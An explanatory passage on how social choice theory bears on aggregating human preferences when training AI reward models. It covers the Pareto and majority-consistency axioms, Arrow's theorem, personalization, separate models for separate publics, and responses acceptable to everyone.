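Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are conditions a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward-model training against two axioms in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking, provided the reward model can represent it.

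They prove that Bradley-Terry training can break both conditions when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The second failure is less surprising. In the earlier example with a third response, Z, majorities favoured X over Y and Y over Z, but training gave Y the highest score because the scores follow Borda count. If Z is a near-copy of Y, the same example also breaks a third condition, independence of clones, which says that adding a duplicate should not change which of the other responses wins.

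Breaking Pareto optimality is stranger, since it means overruling a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it can happen even with one person. In a version with invented numbers, response A scores (1, 0) on accuracy and courtesy, B scores (0, 0) and C scores (-0.01, 0.01). Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.1 and courtesy a weight of 1 values the responses at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so they prefer C to B. When a reward model is fitted to this person's three pairwise choices, with a limit on the total size of the weights, putting nearly all the weight on accuracy reduces the loss most, because both comparisons with A involve a large difference in accuracy. The fitted weights are about 1 for accuracy and 0.004 for courtesy, which puts C below B. In a group, disagreement can act like the limit on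 the weights, because large score gaps increase the loss on pairs that people dispute.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. They also show that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, when comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the differences between responses are equally large. This suggests that choosing pairs more evenly could help, though majority consistency can still fail. All these proofs show that failures are possible, but they don't measure how often large reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features along with the weights, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

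Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that meets both conditions. It favours responses that win more majority contests, but never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule has to protect unanimous preferences explicitly because, as they prove, any rule for weighted-sum scores that uses only majority results must sometimes violate Pareto optimality.

Arrow's theorem explains why no rule can meet every attractive condition. Arrow asked for a rule that turns people's rankings into one consistent ranking and

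- works for any combination of individual rankings;
- ranks A above B if everybody does;
- ranks A against B using only people's preferences between those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Standard training with unrestricted scores does not meet the third condition, which is why Z could change the order of X and Y.

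Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if there are only two responses, since majority vote then meets every condition. It also doesn't apply if the developer can compare how strongly people feel, or if opinions always follow a restricted pattern, such as when everyone prefers responses closer to their own position on a single left-right line. The developer still has to aggregate opinions in these cases, because the three-step argument holds even with two responses.

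### Personal answers and separate models

The most direct solution is to give different users different responses. If the model learns each user's taste, which may take only about ten comparisons, it can give X to the 60 who prefer it and Y to the other 40. This resolves nearly all disagreement over private matters of style, such as length or formality.

Even if a model customizes its responses, the developer must choose a default for users whose preferences the model doesn't know. Suppose 30% of users have revealed a preference, and 60% of the rest prefer response X. If X is the default, the other 40% of that group, or 28% of all users, get the response they like less. The developer must also set limits on customization, which apply to everyone, including users who object to them. Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want such limits because personalized answers may narrow what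 people read and reinforce what they already think.

Personalization also counts only the user's preferences. If a landlord asks for a harsh letter to a tenant, the tenant has a stake in the answer but can't adjust the model's settings. A personalized model therefore still has to settle a disagreement, here by weighing the landlord's preferences against the tenant's.

Steerable models let users choose a perspective, which avoids guessing it. The developer still decides which perspectives are available and what each one implies when its supporters disagree.

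Separate models for separate publics reduce the conflict further. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. Suppose two countries are the same size, and 90% of people in one and 30% in the other prefer X. A single model that follows the overall majority disappoints 40% of people. Two models that each follow their own country's majority disappoint 10% in the first and 30% in the second, or 20% overall. Each country still has to settle its own disagreement, and someone has to decide where to divide the publics. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions can't split. A national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

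### Showing every side

A developer could instead put several views in one answer. But in the running example, X is already the balanced summary, and 40 people prefer something else. Giving everyone X settles the dispute in favour of the 60. The developer would also have to decide which views to include, how much space each gets and whether to end with a recommendation.

Offering several complete responses accommodates more disagreement, because users can pick the one they prefer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that when each user picks their favourite from a well-chosen set of $k$ responses, the set can win at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons with any single-response policy. The guaranteed share is 1/2 with one response, 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine. Drawing more responses from a Nash policy doesn't achieve this, so the set has to be designed as a whole. Few users will want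 to read nine answers to a question about basic income, which limits how large the set can be in practice.

A model can't offer a menu of options when it has to act. An AI moderator either removes a post or leaves it up, and it can't decide separately for each reader if the question is whether the post should be public at all. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining preferences into one can be useful when a system must choose an action.

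### When one response is acceptable to everyone

Some disagreements hardly need settling. If people rank responses differently but all find X acceptable, choosing X wrongs nobody, and which acceptable response is chosen matters much less. Chua and colleagues found signs of this in Malaysia. Under a rule that picks the most accepted response for each prompt, the third response won only 14 of 107 prompts. Yet at least two of the three judges accepted it on 73 prompts, almost as many as for the other two responses (79 and 80).

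A response is less likely to be acceptable to everyone as the public grows. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting a response, three people will all accept it 86% of the time, but 100 people will do so only 0.6% of the time. With a large public, a developer will normally have to settle for a threshold, such as acceptance by 90% or 95% of people. That threshold is also an aggregation rule, and it gives people a reason to call every response except their favourite unacceptable.

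The reply therefore works best when people care about different things, as in the film reviews, or when the stakes are low enough that they can accept their second choice. It fails when one side requires what the other finds unacceptable. If some participants think a chatbot must say where the evidence on basic income points, and others think it must never do so, no wording will satisfy both.
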